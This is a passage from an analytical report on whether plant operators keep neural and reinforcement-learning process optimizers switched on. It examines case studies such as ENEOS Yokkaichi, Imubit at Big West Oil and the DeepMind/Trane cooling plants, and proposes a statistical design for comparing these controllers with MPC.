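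Smuts was at least as concerned about what happens after an operator turns the system off. Someone on site, whom he called a champion, has to ask why, then train the operator or fix the fault and get the system running again. Without that person, he warned, all these systems would end up off. A typical refinery has a team of engineers to maintain its advanced controllers, but a power station often has no such specialist, and sometimes the whole company has none. The survey's respondents also named the shortage of skilled people as an obstacle, along with a lack of money and doubts about whether the technology was proven.

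EPRI had found the same pattern six years earlier. At several plants where the software had worked well, it went out of use as soon as its champion left. This happened to GNOCIS on a unit at the Kingston plant in Tennessee, and to Ultramax at three plants owned by Dynegy, which also owned Baldwin. Keeping an optimizer running did not take much work. EPRI estimated that it needed 10–20% of one engineer's time once it was running in closed loop, while the utilities it interviewed thought 15–25% most desirable. One engineer who could spare only 5% called that clearly inadequate. A vendor's support contract typically cost $20,000–40,000 a year, compared with about $400,000 to buy the software for a plant's first unit.

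### Neural optimizers still running

Neural optimizers remained in use after 2005. The best recent figure is from *Long-Term Hybrid AI-Expert Combustion Optimization System...* (Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues, 2020), a two-year study of a neural optimizer with more than 80 manipulated variables. The optimizer's service factor was above 86%, about the same as the average Shell had reported for its mostly linear controllers. NOx fell by more than 22.5%, and the researchers describe operator acceptance as high. Some of them worked for the vendor, Griffin Open Systems, and they don't report how many of the variables operators left the optimizer free to adjust.

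A neural optimizer from Siemens went into service on two units at the Antelope Valley station in North Dakota in March 2017. About 18 months later, Power Magazine's *Combustion Optimization to Improve Heat Rate and Lower NOx* reported that it had run "almost continuously". Operators could return to the ordinary DCS set points at any time. An engineer from Siemens and one from the plant's owner wrote the article, which does not give the percentage of time the optimizer was on.

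Plants were still adopting such systems in the 2020s. *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping*, the final report of a government-funded project that ran from 2019 to 2023, lists similar methods at five other American units and six more on the way. Turbomachinery Magazine's *AI, ML Talks at POWERGEN 2024 with Siemens Energy, Jeffrey Energy Center* (2024) describes closed-loop optimizers on two of a coal plant's three units. Neither source gives hours of use. Both describe working installations, and abandoned optimizers rarely get articles, so these cases show that operators can keep using a neural optimizer for years, but not how often they do.

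### Opacity or staffing?

Two comparisons within EPRI's review suggest that staffing mattered more than opacity. The first is between two utilities, Ameren and Cinergy, that both bought Pegasus's neural software. At Ameren's Labadie plant, the software had run on four units for more than four years, supported by three plant-performance engineers. Cinergy installed it on virtually all its units above 160 megawatts, and operators turned a number of them off. The networks were presumably about equally hard to understand at both companies, so opacity alone can't explain the difference. The second comparison is with Ultramax, which used no neural network and still had no surviving installations.

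The support could come from the plant's own staff or from the vendor. Ameren rarely called its vendor, while the small Roanoke Valley plant left nearly everything to NeuCo, which monitored the optimizer remotely and made the necessary changes.

Opacity could still have mattered indirectly. Part of a champion's job is to find out why the optimizer made a strange move and explain it to the operator, which is harder with a neural network than with a linear model. This might make little difference at a plant with good engineers, but at a plant with none, operators could switch off a neural optimizer the first time it surprises them. Testing this would require a comparison of neural and linear optimizers on similar boilers with similar staff, and nobody seems to have published one.

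## How have operators used reinforcement-learning optimizers in working plants?

Few public accounts describe RL optimizers in working plants, and hardly any record how often operators switched them off. The longest-running optimizer controls a distillation column in Japan. It ran for 35 days in 2022 without a manual takeover and was still in use in 2026. But during those 35 days, operators considered stopping it and phoned to ask whether they could.

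### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The column is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a synthetic-rubber business that belonged to JSR Corporation until April 2022. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at similar temperatures. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level and to save steam by using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Plant staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with APC, partly because of changes in the weather.

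The RL optimizer, supplied by the control-system vendor Yokogawa, moved both valves itself. Operators could stop it and return to ordinary DCS operation, which meant adjusting these valves by hand again. Fixed rules limited what the optimizer could do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block unsafe actions) stayed active.

The two companies introduced the optimizer slowly after starting the project in August 2020. Yokogawa trained it on a simulator of the plant, and engineers then compared its choices with past and live plant data. Their checks included how it behaved when problems occurred and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team went back to training.

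The optimizer then ran in advisory mode for six months. Operators reviewed the valve settings it recommended and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This probably added little work, because they had already been setting the same valves every 15 minutes. Neither company seems to have published the share of recommendations that operators rejected.

Closed-loop control ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reported at the time that "basically, no human intervention was required". Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in ENEOS Materials' production technology department, later went further, saying there had been no manual takeover and no off-specification product. If so, the service factor for the five weeks was 100%.

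The operators were less comfortable than that figure suggests. A member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa's interviewer about several calls from operators asking if it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous at first because it operated the valves in ways they had not thought of. Unlike the power-station operators Smuts described, they asked before acting, and the optimizer stayed on. Perhaps the person who took the calls reassured them, or perhaps nobody wanted to be responsible for ending a government-subsidized demonstration. They also had someone to call, which an operator on an ordinary night shift may not have. Staff say the operators are now comfortable with the optimizer and that people can learn from watching it.

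After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of another year, through outdoor temperature swings of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the optimizer. In 2026 Sakura said it had been in routine production for more than four years, with no problems related to the model. Those four years must include the trial, since formal adoption came only in March 2023. Neither company seems to have published the optimizer's hours of use after the first 35 days. ENEOS Materials clearly chose to keep it, but operators could have switched it off for an hour or a week at a time without any public record of it.

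Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how changes to the plant affected the optimizer. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. According to the interview page, a new, more stable version began running in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old version still worked and the new one worked better. But it would be wrong to cite Yokkaichi as a plant where one policy ran unchanged for four years.

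The optimizer used about 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. This figure covers only the steam used for that task, and it doesn't show how RL would compare with a working MPC, because these valves had none.

Sakura said that ENEOS had not wanted to replace PID or APC where they already worked well, and had looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action. That choice is probably a major reason the optimizer stayed on, because operators who switch it off have to go back to adjusting two valves 96 times a day. Operators lose far less by switching off an optimizer where conventional control already does the routine work. The Yokkaichi record is therefore better evidence about RL replacing tedious manual work than about RL replacing MPC.

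All these accounts come through Yokogawa: two press releases, a customer story on its website, and coverage it sponsored of its user conference. But much of this material reports what the plant's staff said, and Yokogawa would have had little reason to make up the phone calls.

### Several agents at Fadhili

Yokogawa has since applied the same algorithm to a larger task at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated RL agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the gases, and steam then heats it to drive them off so the plant can reuse the solution. Circulating less amine saves steam and pumping power, but if the plant circulates too little, the natural gas will not meet its specification.

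Yokogawa (2025) reports that it integrated the agents with the plant's main control system to use the existing safety functions, but does not say who can stop the agents. As at Yokkaichi, engineers trained the agents on a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them. They then introduced the agents in three phases, one section after another, until the agents controlled the core of the process. In the initial results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, with a "significant decrease" in manual intervention by operators.

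Yokogawa announced this in October 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under way, and gave no start date or hours of operation. The decrease in manual intervention is the closest thing to switch-off data, but Yokogawa did not quantify it. It may also refer to adjustments operators no longer have to make, rather than to how often they take over from the agents. Aramco's experience with MPC and operator training probably makes it a favourable site for such a system.

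### Google's operators ask for closed loop

At Google's data centres, unusually, operators' complaints led to more automation. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and entered themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that operators learned some better practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

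The next version ran in closed loop. Every five minutes it sent its choices to the local control system, which checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could exit AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the site's existing rules. Over nine months the energy saving rose from 12% to around 30%. Gamble and Gao, who worked on the system, give no figures for how often operators exited AI control.

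The designers reportedly gave up some savings by deliberately confining the system to a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen later. This does not count as clamping because the system started with that range.

### How the DeepMind and Trane optimizer chose a move

Luo and colleagues used this approach at two cooling plants outside Google, one at a university and the other in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The optimizer chose water temperatures, flows and pressures, and how many pumps and cooling towers to run. A separate hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run. Chillers were not to switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the optimizer's neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

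Every five minutes, the optimizer first generated about 100,000 candidate actions, most of them close to the current settings. All the candidates satisfied 59 constraints on the actions themselves, such as the lowest temperature the optimizer could set for a chiller.

Ten neural networks then predicted what would follow from each candidate. They had the same structure and learned from the same data, but started from different random values. Each network predicted the energy use and 24 readings that had to stay within limits. The average of the ten predictions, μ, served as the forecast. Their standard deviation, σ, showed how much the networks disagreed, which tends to happen when an action is unlike anything in the training data. For a reading c with an upper limit u, the optimizer kept action a only if

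$$\mu_c(a)+\sigma_c(a)\le u_c$$

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks forecast 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum is 44.9 and the optimizer keeps the action. If the standard deviation is 0.6 instead, the sum is 45.2 and the optimizer discards the action, even though the forecast is within the limit.

From the actions that remained, it usually chose the one with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use:

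$$a^*=\arg\min_a\left[\mu_E(a)+\sigma_E(a)\right]$$

In 5% of steps, the optimizer explored instead, choosing partly at random among actions so that it could learn from the result. It favoured actions that might save energy but for which the networks' predictions differed. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 experiments a day. Operators of coal-fired boilers had disliked this kind of disturbance from earlier neural optimizers.

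The team retrained the networks every day. It found that the networks learned more from days when the optimizer was in control than from the much larger record from the old controller, which had nearly always made the same choices. An optimizer of this kind therefore loses useful training data whenever someone switches it off.

### Who stopped the DeepMind and Trane optimizer?

Trane's existing rule-based controller ran each plant by default. The plant accepted the optimizer's recommendations only after the operator of the building-management system had turned on a switch. Control returned to the rule-based controller automatically if the optimizer broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, or if a software bug or conflicting constraints kept it from producing an action. DeepMind or Trane could also disable the optimizer by hand if either was uncomfortable with its recommendations.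 After that, Trane had to turn the switch on again before the optimizer could resume.

Each trial lasted three months. The optimizer and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They excluded the two hours after each changeover. Energy use was about 9% lower under the optimizer at one site and 13% lower at the other, although engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand.

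This design is better for measuring energy savings than disengagement. The optimizer was off every other day regardless of what anyone thought of it, and an uneasy operator never had to put up with it for more than a day at a time. The experiment also paused at one site during August, for reasons Luo and colleagues don't explain.

They do report several problems that stopped the optimizer from working. At some steps it found no permitted action. The engineers traced this to conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to correct them. The facility managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and had chosen some of the values themselves. The engineers also noticed that the old controller was taking actions the optimizer would have taken if the constraints had allowed it, so they relaxed those constraints.

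The effect was much like the clamping at Boder's refinery, but here the engineers compared the two controllers regularly and noticed.

Bad data caused other interruptions. Sensors stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. The system detected many of these faults automatically, but the team found some only by watching performance closely or by noticing that the optimizer had been "kicked out" of control. Luo and colleagues do not count the interruptions or distinguish the automatic ones from those in which a person lost confidence in the optimizer.

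Some of the optimizer's correct actions could easily have looked like faults. At one point the temperature sensors in the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The optimizer had learned to set a chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. An operator who knew the limit but not the sensor error might reasonably have switched the optimizer off.

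### A data centre that widened its permission

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues tested an RL optimizer in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The rooms housed the servers of a large video-sharing website. The optimizer set the fan speed and water-valve opening of the air-cooling units. PID controllers normally adjust these settings one unit at a time.

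The company that ran the data centre decided how many cooling units the optimizer could control. At first it allowed four in each room, out of 10 in one and 11 in the other. When the results were good it allowed six, and later all of them. Units not yet under the optimizer's control stayed on PID. This is the reverse of clamping, because the company widened the permitted range as its confidence grew. Baldwin's operators had similarly enabled more of their optimizer's settings over time.

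Zhan and colleagues used offline RL, training the policy entirely on 15 to 20 months of operating records from each room, with no training in a simulator or by experiment on the live plant. Before connecting the policy, they inspected the moves it would have made. In operation, they averaged each new command with the previous four so that fans and valves moved more smoothly. The smoothing might also make the optimizer easier for operators to tolerate, though Zhan and colleagues added it to make control more robust.

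The experiments ran at intervals from January to December 2024 and totalled more than 2,000 hours. The longest continuous run described in detail lasted 14 days, with four of one room's ten units under RL control, so effective use for the whole room was at most 40% even if nobody interrupted the run. The reported runs with all units under RL control lasted 24 hours in one room and about 55 hours in the other.

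Energy use by the cooling units, relative to that of the servers, fell by 14–21%. The air supplied to the servers stayed below its 25°C limit throughout. Zhan and colleagues don't say whether there were any overrides. The optimizer was off for most of the year simply because no experiment was scheduled, so the 2,000 hours can't be used to calculate a service factor. Four of the researchers worked for Global Data Solutions, which helped to fund the project and supported the experiments.

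### A heating network where the old rules did better

The other accounts all describe an improvement on the previous control, but in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), RL mostly did worse. The plant was a heating network at the ETA Research Factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, with a gas boiler, a heat store and two engines that generate both heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the RL optimizer decided whether to run the boiler and each engine, and whether to charge or discharge the store.

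The optimizer overwrote a rule-based controller's decisions, while local controls continued to operate the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range (45–85°C during production), the rule-based controller took over automatically until the temperature was back in range. RL control then resumed without a person having to turn the optimizer on again, unlike in Trane's cooling plants. Automatic takeovers of this kind don't count as disengagement.

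Engineers trained the policy in a simulation calibrated with plant measurements, then ran it on the real network for three days.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

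In simulation, RL cut operating costs by 18%, but on the real network it raised them by about 4% and left the water further below its target temperature, though it slightly reduced carbon dioxide emissions. The real runs were short and started from different conditions, so the exact differences may not mean much. Still, an operator would have had good reasons to switch this optimizer off.

The policy also behaved strangely, never running the second engine and repeatedly switching the heat store between charging and discharging. This helped keep the network stable but didn't take advantage of changes in the price of electricity, partly because the policy had no forecasts. Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be less willing to accept a pattern so different from the familiar rules. However, they don't report any operator's reaction, and the site is a research factory with no production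 to lose.

They also do not report how often the fallback control took over. It may be possible to work this out from *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of results from real runs of RL, MPC and a market-based controller on the same network. Other developers could help a great deal by publishing similar data.

### Water treatment

Water companies have been more cautious, at least in public. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) describes a learning system that made predictions at a working water-treatment plant but did not control any equipment. Its developers first wanted to show that learning on such a plant was feasible. They planned to move on to tasks such as dosing chemicals and deciding when to clean the filters by reversing the flow. They considered feeding the predictions into simple if-then rules, which would be easy to explain to operators.

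*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes an optimizer that recommends set points for the pumps of a water network. It starts from settings that operators have used before in similar conditions, and RL then improves on them. The plan was to introduce the new set points gradually into the existing routine, in case the simulation behind them was wrong. Operators would at first see advice close to their past practice, which would give them less reason to reject it but would also reduce the possible savings.

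WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes commercial software for chemical dosing, pumping and aeration. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports that operators can accept or decline each recommendation from a machine-learning system, which may not use RL. Such a system could easily record the share of recommendations that operators decline, but no water company seems to have published that figure.

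### Evonik's advisory system

The chemical company Evonik Oxeno has kept its operators in charge of every move. It uses its system, COMPAS, at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Among other tasks, COMPAS helps to separate 1-butene from hydrocarbons with similar properties, which takes a lot of energy and resembles the task at Yokkaichi. Plants often make the product in such separations purer than required as a safety margin, and so use more steam than they need to.

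COMPAS does not use RL. Evonik explained in November 2026 that engineers first simulated more than a million operating conditions with a conventional model of the process, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The system reads current plant data and displays a recommendation for running the process, and the operator decides what to do. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%, and the team hopes for savings of 9–18% in the long run.

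Operators would disengage from COMPAS by ignoring its advice. The steam saving suggests that they follow at least some of that advice, but Evonik doesn't say how much.

Evonik also does not say how much work it takes to follow the advice, which may determine whether the system stays in use. Google's operators learned from their advisory system but found it too laborious, and American coal plants had stopped using Ultramax by 2005. It was easier for the operators at Yokkaichi to keep following advice for six months because they were setting those valves anyway and knew the arrangement was temporary.

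### What the accounts record about switch-offs

None of these accounts gives a service factor that can be compared with the 77% and 86% averages for linear MPC. Only the Yokkaichi account gives a number for manual takeovers, and that number covers about 2% of the time the optimizer has been in use. The table leaves out the water projects, for which no closed-loop record seems to be public.

| Deployment | Time in use | Who could stop it | Switch-off data | Source |
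|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS, Yokkaichi | 35 days without a break; over four years in all | Operators | No takeovers in the 35 days; no figures since | Yokogawa, Control Global |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Not given | Not stated | Less manual intervention, but no figure | Yokogawa |
| Google data centres | About nine months by mid-2018 | Operators | None | Gamble and Gao |
| DeepMind and Trane, two sites | Three months each, on alternate days | DeepMind, Trane and automatic checks | Some causes, but no counts | Luo and colleagues |
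| Data centre in China | Over 2,000 hours in separate runs | Not stated; the data-centre company limited its scope | None | Zhan and colleagues |
| Heating network, Darmstadt | Three days | Automatic fallback | No count of fallbacks | Lademann and colleagues |
| Evonik Oxeno (advisory, not RL) | Not given | Operators decide on every move | No figure for ignored advice | Evonik |

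## How much do vendors' claims prove, and what would a fair comparison measure?

Vendors' claims show that RL optimizers run in closed loop on many process units and that some of the people who work with them are pleased. The claims don't show how often operators switch the optimizers off. Measuring that would require a full record of disengagements for a known group of RL optimizers, and a fair comparison with MPC would require a similar record for MPC. Imubit, which sells RL optimizers to refineries and other plants, monitors its customers' controllers, so it probably has much of the RL data.

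### What Imubit's numbers count

Imubit trains a neural network on years of a unit's operating data, then uses the network as a simulator to train an RL controller. The trained controller sends set points to the plant's APC or DCS, typically every few minutes.

In June 2024, Buenemann's *Answering the Important Questions* (2024) reported more than 70 "live" applications, over 20 of them on catalytic crackers. That September, PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* (2024) reported over 90 "deployed". An article in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) still gave more than 90, for refining alone, and by 2026 Imubit's *Videos* gave over 100.

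An increase of 20 in three months, followed by about 10 in two years, would be strange. The September figure may have included controllers that were installed but not running, because customers had switched them off or engineers were still commissioning them. But all these figures are round minimums, so the real growth may have been steadier.

A count of installations that leaves out removals can only go up. In 2005 such a count for optimizers at American coal plants would have been more than double EPRI's estimate of the number still in use. If Imubit's figure is right, customers have trusted the technology enough to connect more than 100 controllers to working plants. That is good evidence that it can work, but it doesn't show how many controllers are still connected or how many hours they run. Imubit also cites more than seven years of closed-loop operation, which is presumably the age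 of its earliest installations rather than a typical age.

The company's evidence of operator approval is weaker. Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control* quotes an unnamed control board operator who says, "I always understand which moves the unit will make." Imubit's *Operations Center* quotes an unnamed process control engineer as saying that acceptance and utilization have grown. That remark would fit growth from 40% to 60% of hours or from 90% to 95%. Operators can also change the controller's constraints and move limits from their own screens, so they could tightly restrict it while its hours of use went up.

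### The same move for the same inputs

Imubit argues that operators can trust its controller because, unlike a language model, "given the same inputs, it gives the same move". This is plausible for a trained network that nobody is changing, but it is also true of linear MPC, the older technology, which operators have often switched off. If a repeatable controller makes a move that looks wrong to the operator, it will make that move again whenever the same conditions return.

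Those conditions will rarely return exactly. Tan (2026) explains in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* that Imubit's model reads one to two hours of plant history before it predicts. With a reading every three to five minutes, that is 12 to 40 past values for each variable. An operator may see the same temperatures and flows as on the previous night but a different move from the model, because an hour earlier the column was warming instead of cooling. A change in product prices can also change the move.

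Retraining can also change the move, so the promise of the same move holds only until the next retraining. According to Imubit's *Discover Your Plant's True Process Relationship*, the company considers at least once a quarter whether a running model needs retraining, and adding or removing a variable always requires it.

Repeatability can help engineers investigate complaints. If the night shift objects to a move, an engineer can run the same data through an offline copy of the controller, reproduce the move, and then change one input at a time to see what caused it. This could make the champion's job easier, but Imubit offers no comparison showing that operators leave a repeatable controller on for longer.

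### Big West Oil's debutanizer

Imubit's most detailed public case is Big West Oil's refinery in Utah, which processes about 36,000 barrels a day. The refinery first used RL on its debutanizer, a distillation column that separates light hydrocarbons from the gasoline made in the catalytic cracker. The column was too small and often ran close to flooding, the point at which rising vapour holds up the liquid and separation breaks down. Operators would adjust either the reboiler heat or the temperature at the top, wait a few hours for the result and then adjust again. The RL controller adjusts both continuously.

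In their PTQ article, Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit advise building the deepest trust with the people who can turn the technology off. According to Buenemann, Big West's operators at first doubted that the controller would work and worried that it would put them out of a job. The team chose the debutanizer partly because operators already understood its two handles. Console operators helped to define the problem, senior operators checked the model's predictions, and the operators received hands-on training in setting limits and interpreting the controller's moves. After start-up, Imubit continued to meet regularly with operators, engineers and managers.

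Legrande and McCloud report that operators began to copy the controller's method, making several small adjustments together, on other units that had no RL controller yet. This is the best sign that operators understood the controller. It is more persuasive than a testimonial, though it still comes from the customer and the vendor.

Most of the measured results concern production. Separation improved within a day or two, and the column's throughput rose by 2%. The 2% figure appears in several places, but according to an earlier issue of PTQ (2025) it comes from an Imubit webinar of June 2024, so the repetitions add no new evidence. On the catalytic cracker, a second controller raised the yield of liquid products by 0.6% at first. The gain slowed when changes upstream altered the feed, and the team retrained the model. None of these accounts gives the length of the comparison periods or describes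 how the team allowed for differences in feed.

The only figure for use comes from Buenemann, who reported "engagement rates well beyond 85% goals" without defining engagement or giving the period. If engagement means service factor, Big West did at least about as well as the 86% that Shell reported for its APC. But if operators had let the debutanizer's controller move only one of its two handles for half the time it was on, effective use would have been a quarter lower than the service factor.

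Buenemann's *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, a newer version of the same case study, omits the refinery's name, both production percentages and the engagement rate, but retains the statement that early buy-in kept the controllers in use. Imubit may simply have wanted to make the case anonymous, but without the figures readers can't compare these controllers with others.

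Even a well-defined 85% engagement rate would not show that operators prefer RL to MPC. Big West had considered APC many times but thought it would take too many resources. The debutanizer's operators had been making the moves by hand, and switching off the optimizer gives that work back to them, as at Yokkaichi. An MPC installed with the same training and vendor support might have had an equally high engagement rate.

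### Honeywell's proof of concept at Borouge

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, announced in January 2026 that it and Honeywell had completed a proof of concept for AI-powered operation. According to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the trials took place in 2025 in live production at the company's Ruwais complex. The results "indicate the potential" for 20% less downtime, an efficiency gain of up to 20%, and operating costs up to 15% lower. These figures are projections, and Borouge did not publish the measurements behind them.

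Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, that June. It is meant to detect abnormal situations early and act on the operator's behalf. In several pilots it made predictions an average of 5–10 minutes before an alarm. That could be enough time to prevent some alarms, but the average covers only alarms that did occur. Operators would also want to know how many alarms the software missed and how many of its warnings were false. If nine in ten were false, operators would probably learn to ignore them.

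Honeywell doesn't describe the product as using RL, and much of the product's work seems to be handling faults, not seeking the most profitable set points. The product is therefore weak evidence about RL optimizers, even if every claim about it is correct. Neither Honeywell nor Borouge gives the hours the software was in control or the number of times operators overrode it. Borouge planned more work to demonstrate the technology's potential before deciding how widely to use it. TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026) reported a new financial target in November 2026, but the target covers AI and digital projects across the whole company.

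### Why published cases look better than typical ones

Vendors tend to publish cases from favourable sites, and their webinars are unlikely to feature customers who abandoned the product. Big West started with an easy column, and ENEOS chose a tedious task that conventional control had failed to automate. Those were sensible places to start, but operators may be less welcoming of later applications. Buenemann acknowledges in *Answers to common questions about closed-loop AI control* that the controller gets harder to explain as control strategies become more complex.

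Vendor support is another reason for caution. Imubit's staff monitor each application, propose retraining when the plant changes, and do most of the retraining. Yet Imubit's *AIO Insights & Resources* compares AI optimization with *unmaintained* APC and says roughly 65% of such APC is disabled within three years. That is the doubtful figure that seems to go back to Shook's article. Even if it were right, the comparison would be between a product that a team supports and one that nobody maintains. Imubit could fairly reply that customers buy the support along with the controller. That matters to a refinery deciding what to buy, but it doesn't show whether operators are more willing to trust RL than MPC.

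Another problem with savings figures is that vendors often calculate them only for the time the optimizer was on. ClimaMind's *Cooling plant case* reports that a pharmaceutical site's cooling plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling under AI control. ClimaMind compared 37 days in September and October with 37 days in June and July, so the weather may account for part of the difference.

Leaving out the hours when an optimizer was off, as NeuCo did at Baldwin, can also exaggerate the benefit to the plant. Suppose an optimizer cuts energy use by 10% in calm conditions, which make up 80% of the year, and operators switch it off for the other 20%. The saving is 10% over the hours it was on, but 8% over the whole year if energy use is otherwise steady.

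Other biases could make RL look less acceptable than it would be on an ordinary column. Early versions of a product have faults that later ones will not, and plants may try RL on processes where MPC has already failed. But vendors have little reason to publish such cases, so the public record probably makes switch-offs look rarer than they are.

### What four years at one plant can prove

Yokogawa calls the optimizer at Yokkaichi "a routine part of operations", and ENEOS Materials has used it for more than four years. Suppose that operators had not switched it off once in exactly four years. If switch-offs occur independently at a steady rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is

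$$P(0)=e^{-rT}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. Any higher rate would make it even less likely.

$$r_{\text{max}}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}=\frac{3}{4}=0.75\ \text{a year}$$

Even four years without a switch-off would be compatible with a true rate of one every 16 months. This bound applies only to that column with those operators, because a single plant can't show how much plants differ.

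The actual record is weaker. The report of no manual takeovers covers only the first 35 days. For that period, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 31 takeovers a year, or one every 12 days. For the whole four years, ENEOS reports only that there were no problems related to the model. Operators might still have switched the optimizer off because a sensor failed, a storm was coming or they felt uneasy. Because the number of switch-offs is unknown, the formula can't give a bound for the four years.

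ENEOS has certainly not abandoned the optimizer, but surviving four years is not very unusual even for neglected controllers. If 65% of them go out of use within three years, and the same share of those remaining drops out each year, about a quarter would still be in use after four years. One surviving RL optimizer therefore can't show that RL lasts longer than MPC.

A larger group would give much better evidence. If Imubit's 100 controllers had run for an average of two years each, the total would be 200 controller-years. Forty switch-offs in that time would give a rate of 0.2 per controller per year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.27. The real interval would be somewhat wider, because several controllers at one refinery may share operators and engineers.

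### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would start by logging every disengagement in the same way for both kinds of controller.

| What to log | How to collect it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time off and time back on | DCS event log | A ten-minute interruption differs from abandonment |
| Form | Switch positions, limits and any ignored advice | Operators may clamp a controller that they leave on |
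| Reason | Operator picks from a short list; an engineer adds the cause later | A strange move and a failed sensor need different remedies |
| Plant state | Feed rate, alarms and recent changes of feed or product | Operators may intervene mostly during upsets |

The log should keep automatic shutdowns separate, such as when Imubit's controller turns itself off after unexpectedly losing one of its variables.

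The main measure could be the time from handover to the first switch-off. Starting at handover excludes commissioning, when engineers routinely turn controllers on and off. Counting only the first switch-off keeps one unhappy crew that switches the controller off every night from dominating the result. The researchers might count only switch-offs that last at least a full shift, so that a ten-minute interruption isn't treated the same as a lasting one. They should also count severe clamping, such as effective use below half its normal level for a week, because site rules affect whether operators clamp a controller or switch it off. Effective use over the whole period would be a useful second measure because it shows how much influence the controller kept after its first switch-off.

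A fair comparison would match RL optimizers with MPCs that run on similar units, are of similar age, have similar fallback control and get about as many hours of engineering support. Imubit's *AI Process Optimization* describes its controller as "NOT a replacement for APC", because it concentrates on a few key handles while APC manages a larger set. If an RL optimizer sits above an MPC, researchers should compare it with a conventional optimizer in the same position. If it writes directly to the DCS, they should compare it with an MPC that does the same.

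Ideally, a company with many similar columns would randomly assign RL or MPC to each. The alternating days that DeepMind and Trane used would not work here, because the schedule itself switches the optimizer off. Researchers should list all the projects before installation, so that failed ones are still counted. A unit with no switch-off by the end of the study still contributes its running time.

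The number of first switch-offs the study needs depends on how large a difference it is meant to detect. With two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

$$D=\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln h)^2}$$

Here D is the total number of first switch-offs in both groups, and h is the switch-off rate for RL divided by the rate for MPC. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size h. The study needs about 66 first switch-offs to detect a doubled rate, and about 191 to detect a rate 1.5 times as high.

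The number of controllers has to be larger, because some will have no switch-off during the study. If the rates were 0.5 a year for MPC and 1 a year for RL, about half the controllers would have a first switch-off within a year, so the study would need about 130 controllers. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.2, it would need about 480 controllers for one year, or fewer controllers for longer. Shared operators would raise these numbers further, by roughly 40% if each site had three controllers with a correlation of 0.2 between them.

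A study of this size is feasible if vendors and operating companies cooperate. Event logs at plants that already use these controllers may show when and how operators switched them off, though probably not why. A one-year study could still mislead, because the formula assumes that the ratio between the two rates stays constant. Operators might switch off RL more often in the first months, while its moves are unfamiliar, and MPC more often later, as its linear model becomes less accurate. Researchers should therefore follow the controllers for at least three years, by which time many neglected MPCs have gone out of use, and report each year's rates separately.

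## Are a reinforcement-learning optimizer's moves harder to explain?

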